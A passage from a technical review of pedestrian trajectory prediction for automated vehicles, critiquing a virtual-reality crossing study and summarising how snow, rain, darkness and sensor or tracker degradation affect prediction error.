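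A more recent experiment found a gain in a similar range. Li, Feng and Krueger (2026), in *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces*, recorded people crossing the path of automated shuttles on a virtual shopping street. Their network also appends the context after its recurrent layers, but it uses different variables, including the angle of approach, whether the shuttle yields, whether it displays a signal, and whether a second shuttle follows. Context and eye gaze together reduced the final displacement error by 8.47%, close to the sum of their separate effects, so context alone reduced it by less.

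### Why validation and test errors disagree

In the distance-based tasks, adding context increased the validation error by 10% at the 30% mark, 9% at the 50% mark and 66% at the 70% mark, where the error was 0.083 metres with context and 0.050 without. On the test set, the error was lower with context. Kalatian and Farooq attribute this reversal to overfitting. They argue that the network without context had adapted too closely to its training data, and that the context variables reduced this effect.

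Overfitting alone is an incomplete explanation, because a network that has memorised its training examples should also do badly on the data held out in each round of cross-validation. If it does well there but badly on the test set, the held-out data probably resembles the training data more than the test set does. When Kalatian and Farooq published the study in *Transportation Research Part C* in 2022, their abstract credited context with a lower prediction error and no longer mentioned overfitting.

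All the test errors are also 1.5 to 5.6 times as large as the validation errors. Kalatian and Farooq describe the test figures as mean errors "over 100 epochs", an epoch being one pass through the training data. If they averaged the test error over all 100 passes, the figures include errors from the early passes, when the network had barely learned anything. A network that learned faster would then have a lower mean error than one that reached the same final accuracy more slowly, and the additional training target in Aux-LSTM may well speed up learning.

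How the researchers divided participants between the training and test data matters more for use on a road. They state that they used 80% of the data for training and validation and 20% for testing, but not whether they kept all of one person's crossings in the same set. In their later waiting-time study, *Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality* (Kalatian and Farooq, 2020), they assigned the data to the two sets at random. If they did the same here, almost every adult in the test set also appears in the training data, with about 24 of up to 30 crossings. For four in five of an adult's test crossings, the training data would include that person's other attempt at the same scenario.

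Splitting the time-based data at random by sample would be even worse. The 3,276 crossings yielded 58,654 samples of 20 positions each, or about 18 samples per crossing. If the window advanced one position at a time, each sample shared 19 of its 20 positions with the next, and the network would have trained on near-copies of most of its test samples. The test errors would then understate the network's error on pedestrians absent from its training data, who are most of the pedestrians an automated vehicle meets. Avineri and colleagues avoided the problem by holding out a fifth of their pedestrians.

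Such a split might also inflate the benefit of context. With only 90 scenarios, a combination of the six values often belongs to a single scenario, so the network could infer from it how smoothly the cars brake, how closely they follow one another and whether they are automated. The network receives none of these directly. On a real street, it couldn't infer them from the lane width and the weather.

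### The check on real video

Kalatian and Farooq also trained both kinds of network on real crossings from the dashcam dataset PIE, also from Toronto. Only 47 of its crossings were mid-block and unsignalled. Because the recordings differ from the simulator, the context variables had to change to road type, number of lanes and the ego-vehicle's speed when it first detected the pedestrian. The sequence inputs were the pedestrian's position in the image and the ego-vehicle's speed at each step.

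| Observed | Forecast | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | next 1 s | 38 pixels | 31 pixels |
| 1 s | next 2 s | 79 pixels | 45 pixels |
| 2 s | next 1 s | 45 pixels | 30 pixels |

These are validation errors, and the researchers report no separate test. The 43% gain on the two-second forecast is far larger than the 12% gain on the virtual-reality test set, but it comes from very few people. The 47 crossings supplied 2,051 samples for the one-second forecast and 1,581 for the two-second forecast. The difference is exactly ten samples per crossing, as expected if the two-second window is ten positions longer and the window moves one position at a time. Neighbouring samples are therefore nearly identical here too.

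The ego-vehicle's speed at first detection, one of the new context variables, is a single number that is likely to be different for almost every crossing. If samples from one crossing fell into both the training and the validation data, the network could use that number to identify the crossing and reproduce the path from training. Splitting the data by crossing would prevent this.

The plain network was also a weak baseline. Its error on the two-second forecast was 95 pixels on the training data and 79 on the validation data, so it had not learned even the paths it was trained on. The inputs did not include snow, night, lane width, speed limit or traffic flow, so the check could not measure their influence in real traffic.

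Kalatian and Farooq conclude from the two datasets that context helps most when the observation is shortest. The PIE figures fit this conclusion, but in the virtual-reality test the gain from context was largest, at 16.7%, when the network had observed 70% of the lane and smallest when it had observed 30%.

### Which variables raised the error

Kalatian and Farooq then used SHAP values to measure how much each context variable contributed to the error of the network that forecasts one second ahead from one second of observation. A positive value means that the variable raised the error for that sample.

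- Snow contributed most, and raised the error in every snowy sample.
- Night raised the error in most night samples.
- Higher speed limits raised it, and lower ones reduced it.
- The lowest traffic flow, 530 vehicles an hour, reduced it in most samples.
- A two-way road with a median raised it.
- Lane width had no consistent effect.

The paper plots the result but does not compare the average test error in snow with that in clear weather. The margin by which snow ranks first is therefore unknown and could be one centimetre or ten.

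The sign of the snow values is also puzzling. The software may replace the network's weather input and compare the errors. A snowy crossing with an error of 0.30 metres when the input is "snow" and 0.27 metres when it is "clear" would then get a value of +0.03. A positive value in every snowy sample would mean that the correct weather information made the forecasts worse, whereas an input that the network uses well should lower the error on average. Alternatively, the researchers may have related the size of the error to the conditions, so that a positive value marks a harder crossing. Their interpretation, "higher error due to the presence of that factor", assumes this, but they describe the method too briefly to show which approach they used.

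### What snow and night meant in the simulator

If the ranking is right, only changes in how people behaved can explain it, because the simulator tracked pedestrians without error and the training data contained plenty of snow and darkness.

Virtual snow can change behaviour in fewer ways than real snow, because the participants walked on a dry floor in summer and could not slip or feel cold. The snow shortened the distance they could see, so the experiment tested poor visibility more than winter road conditions. Real snow could have a larger effect because people slip, or a smaller one if caution makes them walk more evenly.

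Kalatian and Farooq attribute the effects of both snow and night to shorter sight distance, which they expected to make paths more erratic. In the 2020 waiting-time study, however, they write that the night scenes changed only the colour of the sky and did not limit what participants could see, so shorter sight distance can't explain the night effect. The idea that people walked more erratically in either condition is also a conjecture. The study doesn't test it directly, although the recorded positions would allow this, for example by comparing how much walking speed and sideways movement varied in snow and in clear weather.

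The explanation that faster or denser traffic causes stress is also an assumption, although *DeepWait* lists stress level among the experiment's measurements. A simpler explanation is that the gaps were short. At the highest flow, vehicles were 3.3 seconds apart on average, less than the roughly 3.7 seconds an average crossing took, so people would more often have had to start in front of a car that was still braking and adjust their pace to it. The speed-limit result needs particular care because an earlier comparison of virtual and real crossings, cited by Kalatian and Farooq, found that people perceived vehicle speed differently in the two settings.

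They suggest that people were less predictable on roads with a median because vehicles came from two directions, but that is also true of two-way roads without a median. The median adds a place to stop halfway, so when someone is walking towards it, a model must predict whether they will stop there.

### What the same experiment showed about waiting

The trajectory study covers people who are already crossing. In *DeepWait* and again in 2020, Kalatian and Farooq studied the time before that, from the start of a scenario to the first step into the road. The 2020 study excluded the young participants and any crossing in which a car and a pedestrian passed the same point less than 1.5 seconds apart, leaving 2,291 crossings.

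They used a Cox proportional hazards model, which David Cox developed in 1972 and which medical researchers use to study survival times. The hazard is the rate at which people who are still waiting start to cross:

$$h(t \mid Z) = h_0(t)\,\exp(\beta_1 Z_1 + \dots + \beta_n Z_n)$$

$h_0(t)$ is a baseline rate that depends only on the time already spent waiting, and the variables $Z$ raise or lower it. A positive coefficient means a shorter wait. A second version of the model replaced the sum in the exponent with a neural network.

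Neither version predicts waiting well. On the test data, the original version reached a C-index of 0.57 and the neural network 0.62. The C-index is the share of pairs of crossings that the model puts in the right order, and guessing gives 0.5.

Unlike the trajectory study, the waiting-time study includes the raw averages for each condition. The p-value compares the first and last levels listed. It is the probability of a difference at least this large if the condition had no effect.

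| Variable | Mean wait | p-value | Effect on trajectory error (SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather: clear, snow | 3.94, 4.19 s | 0.23 | snow raises it most |
| Time: day, night | 3.99, 4.08 s | 0.66 | night raises it |
| Speed limit: 30, 40, 50 km/h | 4.39, 4.06, 3.60 s | 0.001 | higher limit raises it |
| Flow: 530, 750, 1,100 vehicles/h | 3.59, 4.05, 4.49 s | below 0.001 | higher flow raises it |
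| Road: one-way, two-way, with median | 4.31, 4.05, 3.68 s | 0.008 | median raises it |
| Lane width: 2.5, 2.75, 3 m | 3.50, 4.11, 4.46 s | below 0.001 | inconsistent |

Road and traffic conditions changed how long people waited, while snow and night had no clear effect. The order is nearly reversed when the variables are ranked by their effect on trajectory error. Both results could be right, because deciding when to cross is different from walking across. A wider lane may make people hesitate at the kerb without changing how they walk once they start.

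The waiting-time study also gives a reason to doubt the SHAP ranking, because its SHAP values can be compared with average waits. The mean SHAP value for night was +0.38, the fifth largest of 19 variables, which corresponds to a 46% higher rate of starting to cross. If that rate stayed constant over time, waits at night would be about a third shorter, but the average wait at night was 2% longer. Overlap between night and other variables among the 90 scenarios might explain part of this gap. However, the original Cox model also adjusts for other variables, and neither night nor snow was among its significant variables. The ranking of trajectory errors comes from the same researchers, experiment and method, but there are no averages to check it against.

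The p-values appear to have been calculated as if the 2,291 crossings were independent, although at most 113 adults made them, averaging about 20 each. The differences for road and traffic are therefore less certain than they look. Comparing each person's snowy crossings with their own clear-weather crossings might detect a difference that the simple averages miss.

The averages also depend on which crossings the researchers include. In *DeepWait*, people waited 6.3 seconds in snow and 5.7 in clear weather, a difference of 0.6 seconds. In the 2020 study, the difference was 0.25 seconds and the waits were about a third shorter.

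Waiting times varied far more between individual crossings than between conditions. In the 2020 data, 54% of crossings began within two seconds and 6% after more than 20 seconds. The standard deviation was about 4.5 seconds, while the levels in the table differed by at most one second. If a vehicle forecasts that a pedestrian standing at the kerb will set off one second later than they do, the predicted position is wrong by 1.4 metres at a normal walking pace. That is nearly 30 times the 4.8 centimetres by which the context variables reduced the error of the two-second forecast.

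## How snow, rain and darkness change the way people cross

Kalatian and Farooq's participants walked on a dry floor, so slipping cannot explain why virtual snow raised the prediction error. Video of real winter pavements shows more of how snow affects walking. In *Correlates of Pedestrian and Cyclist Falls in Snowy and Icy Conditions*, Bärwolff, Reinartz and Gerike (2021) analysed 190 hours of video from 17 areas around Aachen and Dresden. They filmed in snow during three winters and in other weather during the rest of the year.

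### Walking speed on snow and ice

The median walking speed on flat ground was 1.4 metres per second on both dry and snowy pavements. Downhill, it was 1.6 metres per second on dry pavements and 1.5 on snow. The researchers timed 7,058 people who walked freely without stopping, so the figures exclude anyone who stopped because of the snow.

Ice slows people more. *The walking speed of pedestrians on various pavement surface conditions during winter* (2021) estimates that walking a kilometre takes about one minute longer on the best surface that winter maintenance can achieve than on bare pavement, and about two minutes longer on clean ice. Someone who walks at 1.4 metres per second on bare pavement would therefore slow to 1.29 on the maintained surface and 1.20 on ice. Bärwolff and colleagues also cite a 2003 experiment by Shintani and colleagues, in which people in their twenties averaged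 1.43 metres per second on dry pavement, 1.14 on icy pavement and about 1.23 on ice with grit.

Cold weather makes people walk faster. In Toronto, Gupta, Li and Fernie (2008) measured average speeds of about 1.43 metres per second below −5 °C and 1.23 to 1.28 above 15 °C. This difference is about as large as the slowing on ice. The German study recorded dry conditions in other seasons, so hurrying in the cold may have hidden some of the slowing on snow.

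If someone is already walking, a steady speed that is faster or slower than usual has little effect on the accuracy of the forecast. The constant-velocity model takes the speed from the track, so it predicts a steady 1.2 metres per second as well as a steady 1.4. The difference matters more for a person standing at the kerb, whose track contains no walking speed. If a predictor correctly forecasts that the person will set off, but at 1.4 instead of 1.2 metres per second, the predicted position is wrong by 0.4 metres after two seconds of walking.

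### Unsteady steps

Snow also makes some people walk unevenly. In dry weather, the German researchers rated more than 99% of walkers as steady. On uncleared snow, 11% varied their pace or step pattern or had to stop, and on cleared snow 6% did. The share on cleared snow was 17% among people over 65, compared with 3 to 5% among those aged 15 to 64.

Suppose a person is crossing at 1.4 metres per second when the forecast begins, and then continues at a slightly different speed. If the difference is $\delta$, the constant-velocity forecast is wrong by $|\delta|\,t$ after $t$ seconds. If $\delta$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average error is

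$$\text{mean error} = \sigma t\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,\sigma t$$

| | Speed varies by 0.1 m/s | Speed varies by 0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error after 1 s | 0.08 m | 0.24 m |
| Mean error after 2 s | 0.16 m | 0.48 m |
| Chance of an error above 0.5 m after 2 s | 1% | 40% |
| Chance of an error above 1 m after 2 s | almost zero | 10% |

Tripling the variation triples the mean error, but it makes an error above half a metre more than 30 times as likely.

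These figures allow a rough estimate of how unsteady walking affects prediction error across a whole test set. The estimate assumes that speed varies by 0.1 metres per second for steady walkers and 0.3 for unsteady ones. With 1% unsteady walkers, as in dry weather, the mean error after two seconds is 0.16 metres. With 11%, as on uncleared snow, it is 0.19 metres. The share of errors above half a metre rises much more, from 1.6% to 5.6%.

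When a person's speed varies during a walk, their path is harder to predict. Differences in speed between people matter much less, because each person's track shows how fast that person walks. In *Gait Speed with Anti-Slip Devices on Icy Pedestrian Crossings*, the comfortable speeds of people wearing one model of anti-slip device on uncovered ice ranged from about 1.1 to 1.7 metres per second. A predictor could still forecast all of their paths well if each person kept a steady speed.

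Observing a pedestrian for longer improves predictions when their walking speed is unsteady. Suppose that a person's speed varies randomly around a constant average from one half second to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second. If the predictor uses the speed from the last half second alone, the error in its predicted position two seconds ahead has a standard deviation of 0.67 metres. Averaging the speed over the last two seconds reduces this to 0.42 metres.

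### Snowbanks, hidden kerbs and detours

Ploughs push snow to the edge of the road, where it can block pedestrians from stepping into the road. In the online survey by Bärwolff and colleagues, 37% of the people who answered about pavements said that ploughs pushing snow back onto the pavement was a problem. In an earlier survey at pedestrian crossings in two German towns (Bach and Böhm, 1994), people complained about uncleared kerbs at crosswalks and piles of snow that kept them from crossing by a short route. The surveys didn't record where people crossed, so they don't show how often snow makes people step into the road somewhere else, or how far away.

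Even a small detour like this can cause a large error. Suppose a woman walks along the pavement at 1.4 metres per second, reaches a gap in the snowbank and turns at a right angle into the road. Two seconds later she is 2.8 metres into the road, while the constant-velocity forecast places her 2.8 metres further along the pavement. The error is 4.0 metres, about eight times the mean error for the unsteady walker.

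People also turn into the road in dry weather, but usually in more predictable places. The Bosch network described earlier made better forecasts when it had a map of roads, pavements and zebra crossings. If a snowbank blocks the marked crossing and people use a gap five metres away, the map will show the wrong place. Snow that covers the kerb may cause a similar problem, because people cannot see where the pavement ends and may wait in the road. A predictor that relies on the mapped kerb line could mistakenly treat them as already crossing.

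Snow also affects which route people choose. Fossum and Ryeng (2019), whose work Bärwolff and colleagues summarise, ploughed both pavements of a street in Trondheim, Norway, but salted only one. The share of pedestrians using the unsalted side fell from its usual 41% to 34% when snow lay there and to 29% when there was slush, but black ice made no difference. Fossum and Ryeng concluded that people respond to the surface they can see. People usually choose a pavement long before a two-second forecast begins, so their choice affects where a vehicle meets them more than it affects the forecast error. A last-moment swerve around slush would affect the forecast directly.

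Most of these winter findings come from pavements, and roads may be in better condition. In the German surveys, street crossings accounted for a smaller share of falls in snow and ice than in other weather. The findings from pavements may therefore overstate how unsteady people are when they cross in front of a vehicle.

### Crossing against the signal

Li and Fernie (2010), in *Pedestrian behavior and safety on a two-stage crossing*, filmed people crossing an eight-lane road in downtown Toronto with a refuge island in the middle. In bad weather, people crossed less safely and more of them ignored the signal. A predictor that has learned that people wait at a red light would mispredict these crossings. The constant-velocity model made a similar error in the first example, where its prediction for the woman at the kerb was off by 1.7 metres after two seconds.

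In Sapporo, Japan, Muraleetharan, Meguro and Adachi (2005) found a smaller effect on a different decision, the choice of route. For *Influence of winter road conditions and signal delay on pedestrian route choice*, they filmed commuters walking from a subway station to a university entrance diagonally opposite, on one morning with bare streets and another with snow and ice. People could cross at the first signal, waiting if it was red, and continue on an uncleared pavement, or stay on their side, where road heating kept part of the pavement bare.

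| Signal on arrival | Chose to cross there, bare streets | Chose to cross there, icy streets |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 72 of 73 (99%) | 151 of 154 (98%) |
| Red | 21 of 102 (21%) | 20 of 163 (12%) |

Fewer people waited at the red light on the icy morning, but if ice had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. The signal mattered far more than the surface, and Muraleetharan and colleagues call the influence of the slippery surface low. Their questionnaire, however, suggested that fewer than half of people would take an icy route even with a green light. People's own accounts of how they behave in winter are therefore a poor basis for a behaviour model.

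The Toronto and Sapporo results could share a cause, since people who don't want to stand in the cold might either ignore a red light or take another route. Neither study tested this, and each covers a single site.

### Rain, umbrellas and hoods

Two studies at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University reached opposite conclusions about how rain affects walking speed. In both, volunteers in windbreakers crossed a mock crosswalk in artificial rain. Xie, Li and colleagues found in *Experimental Study on Pedestrian Flow Charateristics at Crosswalks Under Rainy Conditions* that people without umbrellas walked faster in heavy rain. Shi, Tam and colleagues found in *Modeling the Effects of Rainfall Intensity on Pedestrian Speed-Flow Relationships* that uncrowded walking speed fell from 1.23 metres per second without rain to about 1.05 in light rain and 0.91 at 20 millimetres an hour.

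Umbrellas probably explain part of the disagreement. Shi and colleagues did not separate people with umbrellas from those without, but Xie and colleagues did, and found that average speed fell from 0.98 metres per second when nobody had an umbrella to 0.76 when everybody did. The umbrellas in the experiment had a radius of 0.55 metres, compared with about 0.25 for a body, so the centres of two people with umbrellas must be 1.1 metres apart for them to pass without touching, instead of 0.5.

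The finding that rain makes people hurry is less secure than it looks, because the runs also differed in how crowded they were:

| Rain | Mean speed without umbrella | Crowding in the scenarios with no umbrellas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 m/s | three low, two moderate, one high |
| Light | 0.94 m/s | one moderate, one high |
| Moderate | 1.00 m/s | one low, one moderate |
| Heavy | 1.15 m/s | two low |

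People walk faster when they have more space, and the heavy-rain scenarios had the most space. Crowding may not account for the whole difference in speed, since half of the dry scenarios were uncrowded too. The rain labels are also unreliable, because one "heavy" scenario had 2.51 millimetres of rain an hour and one "light" scenario had 3.79.

If rain changes the average walking speed, a predictor can measure the new speed from the track. Umbrellas cause more trouble when people meet, because they have to slow down, tilt the umbrella or step aside. A predictor that learned passing distances from dry-weather recordings would predict these manoeuvres too late. The standard deviation of speed in the Hong Kong experiment was 0.31 metres per second, close to the larger value in the worked example. However, much of that variation reflects differences between people and levels of crowding, because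 the figure covers 1,455 trajectories in 23 scenarios.

Umbrellas and hoods may also restrict what people see. The City of Toronto's *Winter Safety Tips* advise pedestrians to make sure they can still see well when they wear a hood or hat or carry an umbrella, but include no measurements. If a hood hides a car until the last moment, the pedestrian will probably stop suddenly. A person who stops instantly from 1.4 metres per second at the start of a two-second forecast ends up 2.8 metres short of the predicted position.

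### Judging approaching cars in the rain

Rain could also affect when people start to cross by changing how they judge traffic. For *The estimation of vehicle speed and stopping distance by pedestrians crossing streets*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2015) asked 44 adults beside two Beijing roads to estimate the speed of cars 50 or 90 metres away, and measured the true speeds with a radar gun. In sunshine, people judged speeds up to 40 km/h accurately and underestimated higher ones. In rain, they overestimated speeds below 35 km/h and underestimated only those above 45 km/h.

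The researchers fitted a regression to the underestimate $B$, the true speed minus the estimated speed in km/h:

$$B = -16.10 + 0.47\,v - 2.17\,\text{rain}$$

Here $v$ is the car's true speed, and rain is 1 or 0. A car travelling at 60 km/h covers 50 metres in 3.0 seconds. By this equation, people would judge its speed as 48 km/h in sunshine and 50 km/h in rain, so they would expect it to take 3.8 and 3.6 seconds. Rain makes people slightly more cautious, but it removes only about 0.2 of the 0.8 seconds by which they overestimate the time available in sunshine.

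This small effect is uncertain. Only 173 of the 1,032 judgements were made in rain, and adding rain to the regression explained only 0.5% more of the variation. The participants also gave estimates without crossing. Sun and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people choose gaps mainly by a car's distance. If so, a change in perceived speed would have little influence on their choice.

In *Influences of weather on pedestrian safety perception at mid-block crossing*, Zhu, Graham and colleagues used a virtual Hong Kong street in a CAVE, a room with the scene projected around the participant. People perceived more risk in rain and fog, and rain had a stronger effect at dusk than by day. Greater perceived risk could make people wait longer for a gap or cross faster. A longer wait delays the start of the crossing, which a predictor can't infer from the track of someone standing still.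 Faster crossing is easier to handle because the track soon reflects the change in speed.

### Darkness

There is less evidence about darkness than about winter weather. Sun and colleagues tested people only during the day, and two older findings they cite suggest opposite effects at night. In Brown's 1931 experiments, objects seemed to move faster in dimmer light. Horswill and Plooy (2008) found that vehicles in a video-based driving simulator seemed slower when the image had less contrast. Apart from the headlights, a street at night is both dim and low in contrast, so these findings don't show whether pedestrians would accept shorter gaps then.

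The evidence that people misjudge their own visibility is stronger. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why ‘Batman’ Met a Tragic Death on the Highway* quotes psychologist Stephanie Whetsel Borzendowski and colleagues, who write that several studies found pedestrians typically overestimate how conspicuous they are to drivers at night. In one experiment, 48 people walked to and from a parked car until they felt that its driver could just recognise them. They chose the same distances even when researchers had secretly covered the headlights with filters that blocked up to 97% of the light. In another experiment, on a closed road, people greatly underestimated how much reflective clothing would help.

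These experiments measured beliefs about visibility and did not include crossings. If people act on these beliefs, some will step out in front of a car because they expect the driver to see them and slow down. A model trained on daytime behaviour might predict that the same people will wait.

In *Monitoring pedestrian walking dynamics under environmental and policy influences in urban spaces*, Abdelwahab, Kaji and colleagues (2026) tracked pedestrians for a year with fixed cameras in a shopping district in Fukuoka, Japan. Morning commuters walked faster, while behaviour at night was more variable. The difference may come mostly from people being out for different reasons at night, rather than from darkness. Some of the recordings also date from Covid-19 emergencies, when the night-time crowd became younger. If the variation comes from a mixture of slow strollers and people hurrying home,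 it adds little to the error of a predictor that is given each person's speed.

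## How poor light and bad weather degrade the track a predictor receives

A vehicle would predict pedestrians' paths less accurately at night and in rain even if people crossed exactly as they do on a clear afternoon. Darkness, fog and falling snow can degrade the track in the sensors, the detector and the tracker.

### Cameras, lidar, radar and thermal cameras

Because a camera relies on outside light, in the dark it either produces a grainy image or lengthens the exposure, which blurs anyone who moves. A low sun or oncoming headlights can also wash out part of the image. In the night clips that Takken and You collected, New York billboards lit the street in some frames and overexposed others so much that pedestrians were hard to detect. Contrast with the background can matter more than brightness. For example, a poorly lit pedestrian in Tokyo stood out clearly against a bright shop window.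 The survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) describes recordings in which bad weather adds wet-road reflections, ice and dirt on the windshield, and moving wipers.

Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness should hardly affect it. The 36% fall in the lidar score at night in nuScenes therefore probably reflects the night scenes, which contain few objects, more than the sensor. Fog is a real problem for lidar, because droplets scatter the laser pulse on the way out and on the way back. *MUSES* (2024), a dataset of driving scenes, gives the average number of points in a scan and the share that lie beyond 40 metres. Multiplying the two gives the last column:

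| Condition | Points per scan | Share beyond 40 m | Points beyond 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 62,862 | 12.66% | about 8,000 |
| Rain | 53,563 | 14.25% | about 7,600 |
| Snow | 63,713 | 8.59% | about 5,500 |
| Fog | 41,377 | 3.28% | about 1,400 |

Fog removes a third of all points but 83% of the distant ones. Snow leaves the total number of points almost unchanged, possibly because snowflakes return points close to the sensor.

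Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection*, measured how rain and fog affect lidar and radar detection of an adult-sized dummy, placed at eight distances from 3 to 44 metres in an indoor hall. They produced rain of 16 and 98 millimetres an hour and fog with a visual range of 20 and 6 metres, and counted the dummy as detected if it returned at least ten lidar points or one radar point. Fog weakened the lidar signal far more than the radar signal, while rain weakened the radar signal slightly more. In their model, the lidar's loss per metre doubles when the visual range halves, and the losses compound with distance, so in fog the lidar stops detecting distant people first. Heavy rain also produced radar points up to 15 metres from the vehicle that did not come from the dummy.

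Radar is also limited with crossing pedestrians because it directly measures only their speed towards or away from the sensor. If a woman 20 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side walks straight across the road at 1.4 metres per second, her speed towards the radar is only 0.27 metres per second. The vehicle has to estimate the rest of her velocity from her changing position.

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation people give off, so they don't need street lighting. They work less well when a person's outer clothing is about as warm as the background. According to *Nighttime Pedestrian Detection Based on Fore-Background Contrast Learning* (2024), the leading methods on LLVIP, a dataset of paired visible and thermal images, combine the two kinds of image.

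### Missed people

A detector gives each possible person a confidence score and reports those above a threshold. Average precision combines missed people and false alarms over all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five camera detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and tested them in other conditions. These are the results for detecting people with YOLO11m, which did best in clear weather.

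| Condition | People in test images | Average precision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 4,242 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Snow | 778 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Fog | 238 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Rain | 1,826 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Night | 829 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

The detector's average precision fell by 10% in snow and fog, 24% in rain and 35% at night. At night it missed 64% of the people present, compared with 45% on a clear day, but it did not report many more false detections, since precision barely changed. The other four detectors lost between 35% and 49% of their average precision at night. The clear and bad-weather images come from different datasets, which may explain part of each drop.

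The condition that harms detection most can vary. In *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025), rain was worse than darkness. The detection score for pedestrians fell from 0.359 in the default condition to 0.277 in fog, 0.222 at night and 0.151 in rain.

Lowering a detector's threshold recovers some of the people it missed but produces more false alarms. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) set a limit of 20% on missed objects for an already trained camera detector. With one threshold for all weather, the detector exceeded that limit in fog. With a separate threshold for each condition, it stayed within the limit but produced 1.6 to 117 false alarms per image.

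If an image contains no trace of a person, changing the detection threshold cannot recover them. In *AegisBench* (2026), a test of detectors for search-and-rescue drones, a model found 2 of 759 people in 300 dark images. Retraining detectors on artificially darkened images recovered only part of the loss, so some of it may come from the sensor. This is an extreme case, because people look much smaller from a drone than from a car.

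Comparing detection scores by weather can mislead. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) tested how well five lidar detectors found cars in two winter datasets, and detection improved as the snowfall got heavier. Falling snow still made detection worse. In the dataset with the heaviest snow, removing the snowflakes from the scans raised the score by 6.7% on average. But cars in heavier snow also returned more points. Yang and Bos attribute this to snow on the bodywork, which makes a car larger and scatters light back to the sensor from angles at which smooth paint would reflect it away. They did not test pedestrians, who are unlikely to carry as much snow as a parked car.

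Lidar detection scores for pedestrians in snow depend on the detector's training data as well as the weather. In *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026), detectors trained on the clear-weather dataset KITTI scored 11 to 21 on pedestrians in real snow, while detectors trained on snowy scans scored 42 to 50. The KITTI scans come from a 64-channel lidar and the snowy ones from a 32-channel lidar, so the detectors trained on KITTI were tested on a different sensor as well as in different weather.

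### Late starts, gaps and swapped identities

A typical tracker extends each track to the next scan at constant speed and matches it to a nearby detection. To avoid tracking false alarms, it starts a new track only after several detections, and it drops a track that has gone too long without a detection.

Flickering detections delay the start. Suppose a tracker requires three detections in a row and the detector finds a person in each scan with probability $p$. The expected number of scans until the track starts is

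$$\frac{1-p^3}{(1-p)\,p^3}$$

A tracker that needs three detections in a row to start a track takes an average of 3.7 scans if the chance of detecting the person in each scan is 0.9, and 9.1 scans if it is 0.6. At ten scans a second, the track starts about 0.5 seconds later in the second case. These averages assume that misses are independent, but a person in a dark doorway may go undetected in every scan until they step out.

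Gaps in detection cause tracking errors even without bad weather. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados, 2026) tested seven pedestrian trackers on the same lidar detections from a robot on a university campus. Half a second after a person first became detectable, the trackers had stably established 39% to 56% of tracks. When the detector lost someone for one second, the best tracker kept a correct position under the same identity in 45% of cases, the second best in 37%, and the other five in fewer than 1%. When a person was detected again after a half-second gap, three of those five restored the old identity in 60% to 79% of cases.

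If the tracker gives the person a new identity instead, the predictor loses all earlier positions. Takken and You report such breaks in their night-time tracks, and the sample they print from their detection file probably contains one. Track 8 runs from frame 217 to frame 233, just over half a second of video, and the detector found the person in only 10 of these 17 frames. A box labelled track 7 appears in frame 211, close to where track 8 would be if extended back six frames, so the two are probably the same person.

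The tracker can also swap the identities of two people who walk close together. *Towards Robust Human Trajectory Prediction in Raw Videos* (2021) shows examples in which such swaps led to wrong forecasts. *HiMAP* (2026) reports that most published scores are below 72% on IDF1, which measures how consistently a tracker keeps the same label on the same person.

### How position noise becomes forecast error

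Track noise matters mainly because the predictor has to estimate speed from positions. Take a person who walks at constant speed $v$, and suppose the tracker records $n$ positions at intervals of $\Delta t$. Along one direction, each recorded position is

$$p_i = p_0 + v\,t_i + e_i$$

where $e_i$ is a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Instead of using only the last two positions, as in the formula given earlier, the predictor fits a straight line through all of them. The slope of that line is the estimated speed:

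$$\hat{v} = \frac{\sum_i (t_i-\bar{t})\,p_i}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar{t})^2}$$

Here $\bar{t}$ is the average of the times. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the estimated speed is $\sigma$ divided by the square root of the denominator. For evenly spaced times, the denominator equals $\Delta t^2\,n(n^2-1)/12$, so

$$\sigma_v = \frac{\sigma}{\Delta t\,\sqrt{n(n^2-1)/12}}$$

With 10 positions a second, a noise of 0.1 metres and 10 positions, $\sigma_v$ is 0.1 / (0.1 × 9.08) = 0.11 metres per second. With a noise of 0.2 metres and only 5 positions, it is 0.2 / (0.1 × 3.16) = 0.63 metres per second. Multiplying by the prediction horizon gives the resulting position error. For a two-second forecast:

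| Positions in the track | Error after 2 s, noise 0.1 m | Error after 2 s, noise 0.2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.08 m | 0.16 m |
| 10 | 0.22 m | 0.44 m |
| 5 | 0.63 m | 1.26 m |
| 3 | 1.41 m | 2.83 m |

Late detection increases the error more than noise does. Doubling the noise doubles the error, but halving the track from 10 positions to 5 multiplies it by 2.9. Together, these changes raise the error from 0.22 to 1.26 metres, or from 0.27 to 1.39 metres when uncertainty in the start of the forecast is included.

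The estimate for walking on snow assumed that an unsteady person's speed varies by 0.3 metres per second. The short, noisy track has an error twice as large even if the person walks at a constant speed.

Longer tracks help only while the person keeps the same speed. If someone has just set off, a fit over two seconds includes the time they were standing still, so it underestimates their speed.

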